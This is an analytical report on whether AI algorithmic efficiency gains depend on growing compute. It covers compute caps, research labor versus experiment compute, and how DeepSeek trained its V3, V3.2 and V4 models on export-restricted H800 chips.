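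Patel and Han argue that model research mattered mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. As networks and clusters grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out, and moving data between chips can take too long. Researchers solved many of these problems with changes that save little or nothing on a small run. A developer whose compute has stopped growing would already benefit from this work and would have less need for more of it.

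Better data looks more promising for a developer on a fixed budget, but its benefit may also depend on scale, and be smaller for larger models. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste. A large model can learn from almost anything, and strict filtering would force it to repeat the same text many times. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites a paper that found the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until no filtering is best. The 12-fold gain might therefore be much smaller for a laboratory whose compute is already at the frontier when it stops growing. Most of the collections are also selections from the same web crawl, and the supply of text may run out.

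Distillation is another way data can save compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance for about 3% of the compute. However, a distilled model can't go beyond what the larger model can do. If every developer were frozen at the same level, distillation would reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities without adding new ones.

### Annual rates with and without compute growth

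Forethought used figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper to compare efficiency gains with growing and fixed compute. Efficiency improved 21,400-fold with compute growing as it did from 2017 to 2025, but only 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the transformer.

Another comparison holds performance fixed instead of compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, discusses nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training nanochat costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The author guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better learning methods for 5, and tuning the software to the chips for 2.5. The factors other than hardware multiply to 100. The author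 has no experience training language models and offers the breakdown only as a plausibility check.

| Evidence | Compute | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Growing | 2014–2023 | 22,000× | 3.0× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Growing to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 2012–2023 | 3,360× | 2.1× |
| Forethought | Fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2017–2025 | 155× | 1.9× |
| Nanochat, without hardware | Falling, at GPT-2's performance | 2019–2026 | 100× | 1.9× |
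| Patel and Han | Fixed at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2019–2025 | 15× | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2012–2023 | 20× | 1.3× |

The rows measure different things, and only some of them include data. Still, the rates without compute growth are all well below the usual threefold a year. At 1.57-fold a year, methods would improve about 9.5-fold in five years, compared with 243-fold at the usual rate. Forethought concludes from this kind of difference that a legal cap on the size of training runs would become less effective more slowly than people expect, so governments would have less reason to also restrict research on algorithms.

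Even 9.5-fold may be too high if the freeze also covers experiments, because the researchers who found these methods had more compute for experiments every year. If experiment compute also stopped growing, and ideas got harder to find at the rate b = 1 in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's equation, efficiency gains that started at 1.57-fold a year would total only about 3.3-fold after five years.

The experiments, however, leave out much of what has improved recently. Patel and Han's tests are mostly easy multiple-choice questions, and neither they nor Gundlach and colleagues studied post-training. Their figures therefore omit the roughly tenfold saving in pre-training compute that came with reasoning models. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six of the field's more than 40 innovations. One of the researchers replied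 that they had aimed to explain progress only up to 2023, and that many of the listed innovations came later.

The missing methods may also depend on scale, so adding them would not necessarily strengthen the case for gains under a fixed budget. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain from mixture of experts grows with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. Gundlach and colleagues had counted that gain as a constant factor of 2. Reinforcement learning also works poorly on small models, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task for there to be anything to reward. But today's largest models already succeed often enough, so developers could keep improving reinforcement learning if compute were frozen at the level those models use.

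### Research aimed at a fixed budget

All these measurements come from a period when most researchers expected more compute soon. A company whose compute doubles twice a year has little reason to perfect a method that works only at this year's scale. Methods whose benefits fade as models grow tend to drop out of the standard recipes, so a study of those recipes will miss them. Ho and colleagues mention that some tokenizers and training settings may become obsolete in this way, and that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers on very small compute budgets. A laboratory with fixed compute could keep whatever worked best at its own scale. If scarcity also led it to search harder, past rates would understate what it could find.

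Since May 2024, programmers have competed to train a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to a set loss in the shortest time, which gives some evidence of how a search for efficiency gains proceeds. An analysis posted in the comments on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* found that early entries brought large improvements, including a new training algorithm called Muon, which another commenter credits with about a twofold gain. After roughly the twelfth record, new records kept coming but improved the time by less. Part of the speedup came from fitting the software to the chips, and that gain is limited because a chip can't exceed its peak speed.

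Epoch AI thinks that large gains at fixed compute are probably hard to find, because otherwise somebody would already have found them. This is reasonable for small budgets, which many academics have worked with all along, but weaker at the frontier. Few laboratories can train models with 10²⁶ FLOP, and they have usually moved on to larger runs within a year or two. Forethought suggests that each new level of compute makes another set of methods worth finding. If compute were frozen, researchers would have years to look for the methods worth finding at that level. Nobody knows how much they would find, and we can't tell from models trained with a millionth of that compute or less.

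### Experiments that could settle the question

Whitfill recommends experiments that randomly assign compute or algorithms, which would avoid the bias in historical data. Two experiments would answer different parts of the question.

One option is to repeat Patel and Han's comparison with much more compute, harder tests and post-training included. Researchers would train the 2019 and 2025 recipes, tuned with equal care, at several compute levels up to about 10²³ FLOP. If the newer recipe's advantage stayed near 15-fold at every level, most of that progress would have been available without larger runs. If the advantage rose to several hundredfold as compute increased, a developer with fixed compute could expect efficiency to improve far more slowly than it has historically. One run at 10²³ FLOP would take about 70,000 hours on a single Nvidia H100 at 40% of its peak speed, or three days on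 a thousand of them. Most universities could not do a full set of such runs, but a large AI company easily could.

This would still measure only methods that researchers developed while compute was growing. To test what researchers could do under a freeze, an organization could randomly divide research teams into two groups with the same compute for experiments. One group would look for the method that performs best at 10²¹ FLOP, and the other for the best method at a thousand times more. After a year, the organization would compare both groups' methods at 10²¹ FLOP. If the first group's methods needed several times less compute for the same performance, the historical record would understate what research can achieve on a fixed budget. If both groups' methods performed about equally well, the low rates in the table would be a better guide to progress under a freeze.

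## Whether better methods can be found with small experiments

A laboratory on a fixed budget can look for methods that suit its own scale, but it has to test them. If a useful test takes a large training run, it will find few methods however hard it looks. Published research gives some idea of how much compute past discoveries took.

### The compute behind 36 innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. From the paper that introduced each one, Barnett estimated the combined speed of the researchers' chips and the total FLOP of their experiments, mainly by adding up the compute of every model they trained. The experiments behind the transformer came to 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight Nvidia P100s. Eight H100s running at 40% of peak speed could do that much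 arithmetic in under four hours.

Experiments for nine of the 36 innovations used negligible compute. Most of these nine speed up a calculation without changing its result, so a few training steps were enough to check them. For the other 27, the compute used in experiments grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38).

Barnett then counted how many innovations would have been possible under a compute cap. About half took no more FLOP than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Capping hardware at the speed of eight H100s would also have allowed about half of them. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

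Barnett's most important caveat is that his totals leave out failures and early exploration, because papers describe experiments that worked. He also counts only the paper that introduced each method, although checking a method at full scale often takes much more compute. The catalog omits post-training and any methods that closed laboratories have not published. He calls his totals a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute they needed, because researchers with fewer chips would have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones sooner.

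The uncounted compute is probably large. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found from the stock market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, that both spent most of their R&D compute on experiments and other work outside final training runs, as OpenAI did. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that these companies still need those experiments even though they can learn from stronger rivals.

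Even so, failed experiments alone would not overturn Barnett's result. If every innovation had taken ten times the compute he counted, 15 of the 36 would still fit under the GPT-2 cap, and about a third would fit at a hundred times.

A bigger problem is that the half that would be possible under a cap is almost all older work. At most one of the eight innovations from 2024 fits under the GPT-2 cap, and the other seven each took at least 6.6 × 10²² FLOP. Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation, excluding those with negligible FLOP, will take 10²⁴ FLOP. Some of this growth may have happened because researchers had more compute, not because they needed it, since he finds that teams with more hardware used more FLOP. The hardware result is also weaker than the FLOP result, because he has no hardware figure for 13 innovations, including nine of the 11 that took the most FLOP.

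The count also gives every innovation equal weight. If the advances that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate, as the research described by Epoch AI suggests, the surviving half would account for less than half of the progress. The transformer is an exception, at least in its first experiments. It brought one of the largest gains in the catalog and was among the innovations that needed the least compute to discover.

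### What each kind of method needs

How much a small laboratory can establish about a method depends on the test the method needs. The table sorts methods by that test. A small laboratory here means one with a single machine containing eight H100s.

| Kind of method | Examples | Test needed | What eight H100s can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact speed-up | FlashAttention, ways of splitting a model across chips | Same output, less time or memory | The speed on a few chips, but not across hundreds |
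| Constant gain | New normalization or activation function | Loss at one size, with checks at a few others | The size of the gain, and roughly whether it is constant |
| Gain that grows with scale | Transformer, mixture of experts | Loss at several sizes, then a run near the target size | That the gain is growing, but not how large it will become |

Barnett marks 13 of his 36 innovations as exact speed-ups. Most of these would still be possible under a cap on FLOP, but a cap of eight H100s would rule out most of them. For example, the experiments for PTD-P, a way of splitting a very large model across a cluster, used chips with the combined speed of nearly 500 H100s. This loss matters less because a laboratory with eight chips has no use for a method of coordinating thousands. Eight-bit arithmetic is not an exact speed-up because it rounds the numbers, so researchers must train models to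 check that it preserves quality. The experiments for one such method, FP8-LM, took 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP.

Gains that are the same at every scale suit a small laboratory best. With eight H100s, it could repeat the published experiments on RMSNorm, a way of normalizing signals inside the network, in about 12 hours, and those on the activation function SwiGLU in two days. It would have to measure carefully, because with the scaling exponent that Gundlach and colleagues found for transformers, a 1.17-fold gain lowers the loss above E by only about 1.5%, and chance variation between runs might produce the same drop.

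Gundlach and colleagues warn that a gain that grows with scale can look modest in a small test. Some new methods might even do worse than the old ones at small scale. Limits on compute would then stop researchers from discovering such improvements as well as from using them.

The earlier example of diverging lines shows how this could happen. The new method's gain is twofold at 10¹⁸ FLOP but only 1.1-fold at 10¹⁷ FLOP, and at 10¹⁶ FLOP the method needs 1.6 times as much compute as the old one. A laboratory that tested it only at 10¹⁶ FLOP would reject it, but testing at all three sizes would show the gain rising about 1.8-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, which would be a good reason to continue. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's steeper line this way, using eight old chips.

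Predicting how large the gain becomes is harder. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used small models to derive the older recipe for dividing compute between parameters and data, which Hoffmann and colleagues later corrected. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that traced the error to three causes: the models were small, Kaplan and colleagues left some parameters out of the count, and they used the same warm-up period (the opening phase of training, when the learning rate rises) for every model. More careful small experiments could have avoided the last two. However, the error did little harm within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, so they had no obvious sign of it. Barnett estimates that the experiments of Hoffmann and colleagues took about 10²³ FLOP, which would take eight H100s just over a year.

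The transformer was easier to recognize. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was already about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2017 compute levels. Other methods that would have proved as good at a large scale may have looked poor in their first tests. Researchers probably dropped them, so they can't be counted from Barnett's catalog.

The gap in compute between a laboratory's experiments and its own final run matters more than the gap to the frontier. A laboratory whose largest possible run is 10²³ FLOP doesn't need to know what happens at 10²⁶. If its experiments use a hundredth of the compute of its final run, it has to extrapolate over two orders of magnitude, compared with nearly five for Gundlach and colleagues. When compute is growing, the next run is always larger, so the laboratory has to keep predicting results at larger scales.

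### Trading researchers for experiments

A laboratory that can't buy chips may still be able to hire people, who could choose experiments more carefully and design smaller ones. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, here between research labor and experiment compute. Economists often use a formula in which σ stays constant:

R = (½E^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

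E is experiment compute, L is research labor and R is the combined research effort. The equal weights are only for illustration. Suppose all three start at 1, and the laboratory increases its labor a hundredfold without any more compute:

- If σ is 2, research effort rises 30-fold.
- If σ is 0.5, it rises 1.98-fold, and no amount of labor can raise it more than twofold.

In general, more labor can always make up for missing experiments if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, a lack of experiments eventually limits progress however many researchers there are.

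Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If companies respond to a 1% fall in the price of compute relative to pay by using more than 1% more compute per employee, σ is above 1.

Using raw research compute as the input, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which makes researchers a good substitute for compute. They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. Training runs grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though compute became cheaper. With this input, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the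 estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so the close fit (an R² of 0.98) is little evidence that this version is right. They admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong. In the first, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. The true ratio of research to training compute may also be far from a third, since the estimate given earlier has OpenAI using nine times as much compute for experiments as for final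 runs in 2024. An error in the ratio would not bias the results if it were the same every year, but the ratio may well have changed.

The two versions differ on whether experiments must grow along with frontier models. In Barnett's catalog, the compute used in published experiments grew 2.53-fold a year while frontier training compute grew four- to fivefold, so the experiments shrank by roughly 40 to 50% a year relative to the frontier. This is some indirect evidence that researchers can discover methods without near-frontier experiments, but Barnett's figures leave out much of the later validation, which is most likely to require large runs.

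In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the 2025 findings inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also finds the evidence mixed and says it is unclear whether experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow.

### Unlimited researchers with a fixed number of chips

AI systems that could do the work of researchers would make labor abundant while chips stayed scarce. Tom Davidson's forum post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a case in which ρ is −0.2, or σ is about 0.83. In that case, even an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up progress in AI software only about 30-fold, though that would still be an enormous change. The formula above gives a ceiling of twofold when σ is 0.5 and no improvement when σ is zero.

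A commenter on Davidson's post objected that the ratio of researchers to compute has already changed by orders of magnitude without either input becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this a convincing objection to the simple formula, but a weaker one if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more experiments. Whitfill and Wu answer that better algorithms also make the final run more powerful by the same factor, so a laboratory that must test ideas near the scale of its final run can't run any more tests than before.

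Automated researchers would probably help first with exact speed-ups, which need little model training, but the possible gains are limited. FlashAttention-4 already reaches 71% of its chip's peak speed, so perfect engineering could make the same arithmetic at most 1.4 times as fast. Better prediction from small experiments could bring much larger gains. If results from runs a thousandth of the final size carried over reliably, researchers could run a thousand small tests with the compute needed for one full-sized test. Whitfill and Wu treat this ability to extrapolate as fixed, but many capable researchers might improve it. They might also look for different kinds of algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI systems confined to fixed compute could develop algorithms that make ever better use of small runs.

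Current AI agents show little sign of finding better methods with small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR study in which agents tried to speed up training in NanoGPT, a contest to train a small version of GPT-2. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding gains at about $2,500 per 1% speedup. NanoGPT experiments are tiny, so a shortage of compute is unlikely to explain the plateau. The agents seem to have run out of improvements that were easy to find. However, the agents' progress curve comes from a single run, and newer agents may do better.

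### Evidence that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill's proposed experiment with random compute budgets would measure the trade-off directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest also randomizing the amount of labor, and using AI agents in place of people to reduce the cost. An even cheaper option they suggest is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

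The survey would reveal little about σ. In the formula above, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by 46% if σ is 2 and by 33% if σ is 0.5, a difference too small for a manager to judge. A tenfold increase raises it 4.3-fold if σ is 2 and 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5. An experiment should therefore vary labor at least tenfold, which is much easier with AI agents than with people.

Laboratories could also check how often small tests mislead them. Their records show which ideas worked in small runs and failed in large ones. The records are much less likely to show which ideas failed in small runs but would have worked in large ones, because developers have little reason to scale up an idea that has failed a small test. A large laboratory could test a random sample of its rejected ideas with a thousand times more compute. If almost none proved useful, a laboratory with few chips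 could trust its small experiments to pick out the good ideas. If several did, the smaller laboratory would be missing useful methods that it has no way to recognize.

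## How DeepSeek trained its models on restricted chips

DeepSeek is the usual example of a laboratory that made up for worse chips with better methods. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes those methods, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains how the hardware shaped the design. Nearly all the figures come from DeepSeek itself, though many can be checked against one another.

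### The H800's slower links

The H800 is a version of the H100 that complied with the first American export controls of October 2022. Nvidia cut the speed of 64-bit arithmetic, which language models hardly use, and cut the bandwidth of NVLink, the connection between chips in the same server, from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. The low-precision arithmetic that training depends on stayed about as fast. Heim and Huang say the two chips perform similarly for DeepSeek's workloads.

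Slower links matter because a large model doesn't fit on one chip, so chips must exchange intermediate results throughout training. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in 256 servers of eight. Within each server, each chip's NVLink connection carries 200 gigabytes a second in each direction, or about 160 in practice. Between servers, each chip's InfiniBand network adapter carries 50 gigabytes a second, or about 40 in practice.

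DeepSeek also faced limits on the number of chips it could use. Its network design could connect 16,384, but Zhao and colleagues say "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000.

DeepSeek's most direct response was to avoid tensor parallelism during training. This common technique splits each matrix multiplication across several chips, which must then combine their results in every layer, and the reduced NVLink bandwidth made that inefficient. DeepSeek instead divided the layers among 16 groups of chips and spread the parts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers. To fit the model into memory this way, it discarded some intermediate results and recomputed them when needed, as FlashAttention does.

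### Latent attention

A model that generates text stores the results of its attention calculations for earlier tokens, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to repeat those calculations for each new token. This store is called the key-value cache. The chip has to read the cache from memory for every new token, which often takes longer than the arithmetic.

V3 has 128 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step. In standard attention, each head stores a key of 128 numbers and a value of 128 numbers, for a total of 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 instead uses latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in its V2 model. It compresses each token's internal representation from 7,168 numbers to 512 and stores the compressed version, from which learned matrices recover the keys and values of all 128 heads. It also stores 64 numbers, shared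 by all the heads, that record the token's position. The total is 576 numbers per token in every layer, about 57 times fewer than in standard attention.

This comes to 70,272 bytes per token over 61 layers at two bytes per number, which matches the figure Zhao and colleagues report. A text of 128,000 tokens needs about 9 gigabytes of cache. Standard attention would need over 500 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of six H800s.

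The factor of 57 exaggerates DeepSeek's advantage over its rivals, because they had already moved away from standard attention. They used grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. With it, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B stores 328 kilobytes per token, 4.7 times as much as V3, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B stores 516, 7.3 times as much. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that sharing keys and values reduces quality somewhat, while latent attention performs better than standard attention. DeepSeek itself claims only comparable performance in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*.

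Latent attention mainly saves memory when a model is answering users. It does little for pre-training, in which the model processes whole texts at once and needs no cache. It also helps with reinforcement learning, because the model generates very large numbers of answers to learn from.

### Many small experts

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them to process each token. In 58 of its 61 layers, one shared expert processes every token, and a router chooses eight more for each token from a pool of 256. Each expert is a network of about 44 million parameters, so the experts together hold about 656 billion of the 671 billion.

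This greatly reduces the arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token. Qwen-2.5 72B takes 394 billion and Llama 3.1 405B takes 2,448 billion, because both use all their parameters for every token.

For each token, the router gives every expert a score between 0 and 1, picks the eight highest, and adds their outputs, weighted by score. Without correction, a router tends to favor a few experts. Because the experts are on different chips, this overloads some chips and leaves others idle. Developers usually discourage uneven use with a penalty called an auxiliary loss, but a strong penalty also makes the model worse at predicting text.

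DeepSeek used a correction that is not part of the training objective. Each expert has a bias, which the router adds to the expert's score when choosing experts for a token. After every training step, the system lowers the biases of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises those of underloaded ones by the same amount. For example, if experts A and B start with equal biases and score 0.600 and 0.590 for a token, the router will rank B above A after six steps in which A is overloaded and B is underloaded. The bias affects only which experts are chosen, because the router still weights their outputs by the original scores.

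DeepSeek calls this method "auxiliary-loss-free", but it kept a very small auxiliary loss, with a weight of 0.0001, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

The experts also create network traffic. DeepSeek put 32 of a layer's 256 experts on each of eight servers, so a token's eight experts could be on eight different servers. The system sends a token to each server only once, over InfiniBand, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips in that server. If the eight experts were chosen at random, this would reduce the traffic from eight transfers per token to about 5.3 on average. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four servers, which reduces it to four transfers or fewer.

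### Training with 8-bit numbers

Most developers train with 16-bit numbers. Using 8 bits halves the memory and, in theory, doubles the speed of matrix multiplication. Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time, but Zhao and colleagues say no openly available large model had used it before V3.

Eight bits can represent only a narrow range of sizes. In the format DeepSeek used, the largest number is 448 and the smallest above zero is about 0.002. Software normally multiplies a whole table of numbers by one factor so that the largest becomes 448. If the largest is 1,000, then 0.001 becomes 0.00045, which rounds to zero. One outlier can turn many small values into zero this way.

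DeepSeek contained the errors with three measures:

- It gave each group of 128 activations (the numbers passing through the network) its own scaling factor, and each 128-by-128 block of weights another. An outlier then affects only its own group.
- It corrected a weakness in the chip's addition. When an H800 multiplies 8-bit matrices, it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total. In DeepSeek's test with sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software moves the total to more precise 32-bit units after every 128 products.
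- It kept sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the routers, in higher precision, along with the master copy of the weights.

DeepSeek compared 8-bit and 16-bit training on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens. The difference in loss stayed below 0.25%, which DeepSeek says is within the normal variation between runs. By a rough estimate from the corrected Chinchilla law, making up a 0.25% difference at the larger model's scale would take about 15% more compute. Even that upper limit is small compared with the gain from 8-bit arithmetic, which is up to twice as fast.

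DeepSeek could settle the question well below full scale, but the tests still took a lot of compute. By the 6ND formula, training the larger model, which has about 21 billion active parameters, on one trillion tokens takes 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 4% of V3's training run. Eight H100s would need more than a year for that, so a laboratory with a single machine could not have settled the question.

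Chip designers were adopting a similar approach. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it announced before V3 came out, apply separate scaling factors to small groups of numbers in hardware. DeepSeek's American rivals would soon have these chips, but Chinese laboratories can't easily buy them, so DeepSeek did the scaling in software.

### Hiding communication behind computation

Because V3's experts were spread over eight servers, its chips needed about as much time to exchange data as to compute. Doing one after the other would have left the chips waiting for data about half the time.

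DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, overlaps computation with communication between chips. Training alternates between a forward pass, which makes predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how to correct the weights. DualPipe pairs the forward pass of one small batch of text with the backward pass of another. While the chips compute attention for one batch, they send the other batch's tokens to their experts, and then the two batches swap roles. DualPipe also feeds batches into the sequence of layers from both ends, which shortens the idle time when the sequence fills and empties. Each chip must hold two copies of its parameters, but these take up little memory because the experts are spread across many chips.

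For this method, DeepSeek reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processors for moving data, so about 15% of the chip did no useful computation. Zhao and colleagues found that chips still sat idle for 2.1 seconds of a 19.9-second training step, waiting for their turn in the sequence of layers.

Some ideas failed because of the hardware. Zhao and colleagues devised a logarithmic number format that preserved more accuracy than the usual 8-bit formats when chips exchanged data. Converting numbers into it and back would have added 50 to 100% overhead to communication on these chips, so DeepSeek didn't use it.

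### What V3's training took and cost

V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6ND formula gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Zhao and colleagues report 250 billion operations per token, which would give a total of 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. This differs from the 6ND estimate almost entirely because 6ND leaves out the comparison of tokens with one another in attention. Dividing 3.7 × 10²⁴ by the reported chip-hours gives about 386 trillion operations a second per chip. They report 385 trillion, so the published numbers are consistent.

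That speed is 39% of the H800's peak for 16-bit arithmetic, but V3 did most of its arithmetic in 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high. Much of the chip's capacity was lost to waiting, moving data and computing the parts of the model that stayed in higher precision, so peak arithmetic speed was not the main limit on the run.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* breaks the cost down as follows, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip.

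| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek states that the total leaves out earlier experiments, as Allen told Congress. Heim and Huang say it also leaves out staff time, data and infrastructure. It probably also omits the cost of training the R1-series model whose reasoning ability DeepSeek distilled into V3 during post-training.

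The total of 2.788 million chip-hours is plausible. At the speed Zhao and colleagues measured, 273 billion tokens a day, pre-training would take 54 days on 2,048 chips, or 2.67 million chip-hours. The full total would occupy the cluster for 57 days. The same chips could complete more than six such runs in a year, so DeepSeek could also have run many experiments not included in the $5.6 million.

### Sparse attention in V3.2

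Latent attention makes each stored entry smaller, but the work of computing attention still grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek reduced that work in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) by letting each token attend to only 2,048 earlier tokens, or about one in 64 at the end of a 128,000-token text.

A small extra network, the indexer, scores every earlier token, and the main attention step then uses only the 2,048 entries with the highest scores. The indexer's compute still grows with L², but it has few heads and can run in 8-bit arithmetic, so it needs much less compute per comparison.

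DeepSeek added sparse attention to an existing model instead of training a new one. It first froze the model and trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens to imitate full attention, so that the indexer would learn which tokens the model already relied on. It then trained the whole model with sparse attention on another 944 billion tokens, about 6% as many as were used to pre-train V3.

The new sparse model performed about as well as the old one on DeepSeek's benchmarks. Users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, rated the two about equally. On an independent test of long texts, the new model scored four points higher. DeepSeek says the change made long texts much cheaper to process on its H800s.

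DeepSeek wanted more efficient attention for training as well as for serving customers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* argues that inefficient attention had held back reinforcement learning at open laboratories, because models learn to reason by writing long answers. With the more efficient method in place, DeepSeek spent more than 10% as much on V3.2's post-training as on its pre-training, compared with 0.2% for V3, going by the hours in the table.

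### Compressed attention in V4

Sparse attention doesn't shrink the cache, because a later token might need any of the earlier entries. To handle texts of a million tokens, DeepSeek also had to reduce the number of entries. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how it did this by alternating between two kinds of layer.

In one kind of layer, the model merges every four tokens into a single entry, and an indexer selects the most relevant entries, up to 1,024 in the larger V4 model. In the other, the model merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries. A million tokens become about 250,000 entries in the first case and 7,800 in the second. Both kinds of layer also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, since nearby words usually matter most.

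The table gives DeepSeek's estimates for a context of one million tokens.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Operations per token, relative to V3.2 | Cache, relative to V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 100% | 100% |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 27% | 10% |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 10% | 7% |

These savings apply to very long texts. On a short text, attention is a small part of the computation, and V4-Pro probably uses more operations per token than V3.2 because it has a third more active parameters.

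DeepSeek used its efficiency gains partly to train a bigger model. By the 6ND formula, training V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times as much as V3. V4-Flash took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three-quarters as much as V3. Its base model beats V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks, but not on some coding and mathematics tests. DeepSeek also credits better data and training methods, so attention accounts for only part of that improvement.

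### Which techniques answered the handicap

The H800's particular handicap is slow links inside a server. Few of DeepSeek's techniques respond to that alone.

| Purpose | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Coping with the H800's slower NVLink | Training without tensor parallelism, and the memory savings that made this possible |
| Savings any laboratory would want | Latent attention, 8-bit training, sparse and compressed attention |
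| Making larger training runs possible | Small experts, load balancing, the four-server limit, overlapping communication with computation, a cheaper network design |

Latent attention reduces the memory capacity and bandwidth a model needs. Nvidia cut neither in the H800, so a laboratory with H100s would gain just as much from the method. Such a laboratory would also gain as much from 8-bit training, because the two chips belong to the same generation and add numbers with the same imprecision, which DeepSeek had to correct.

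The four-server limit is harder to attribute to the chip restrictions. Zhao and colleagues present it as a response to the H800, where NVLink is about four times as fast as the links between servers. With H100s and the same network, NVLink would be nine times as fast, which would give even more reason to keep traffic inside servers. The limit is better explained by slow networks between servers, which every laboratory with a large cluster has to deal with. DeepSeek removed it in V4 after redesigning how it divided the work among chips.

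V4 also shows how far software can reduce the need for fast links between chips. For each token an expert processes, the arithmetic grows with the width of the expert, while the amount of data sent stays the same. V4-Pro's experts are 1.5 times as wide as V3's, and each token goes to six of them instead of eight. *DeepSeek-V4* calculates that one gigabyte a second of bandwidth is enough for every 6.1 trillion operations a second, because the chips can send data while they calculate. Bandwidth above that level brings little benefit. An export rule that restricts only the links between chips therefore becomes less effective as developers learn to design models that need less bandwidth.

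Software could do less to speed up answers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the network would limit a model like V3 to about 67 tokens a second for each user, however fast the chips computed. Nvidia's newer GB200 system, which connects 72 chips with links 18 times as fast, would raise the limit to about 1,200. Both limits are theoretical. V3 can predict two tokens at a time, and because the second is right 80 to 90% of the time, this makes generation about 1.8 times as fast, a much smaller gain than the faster links would allow.

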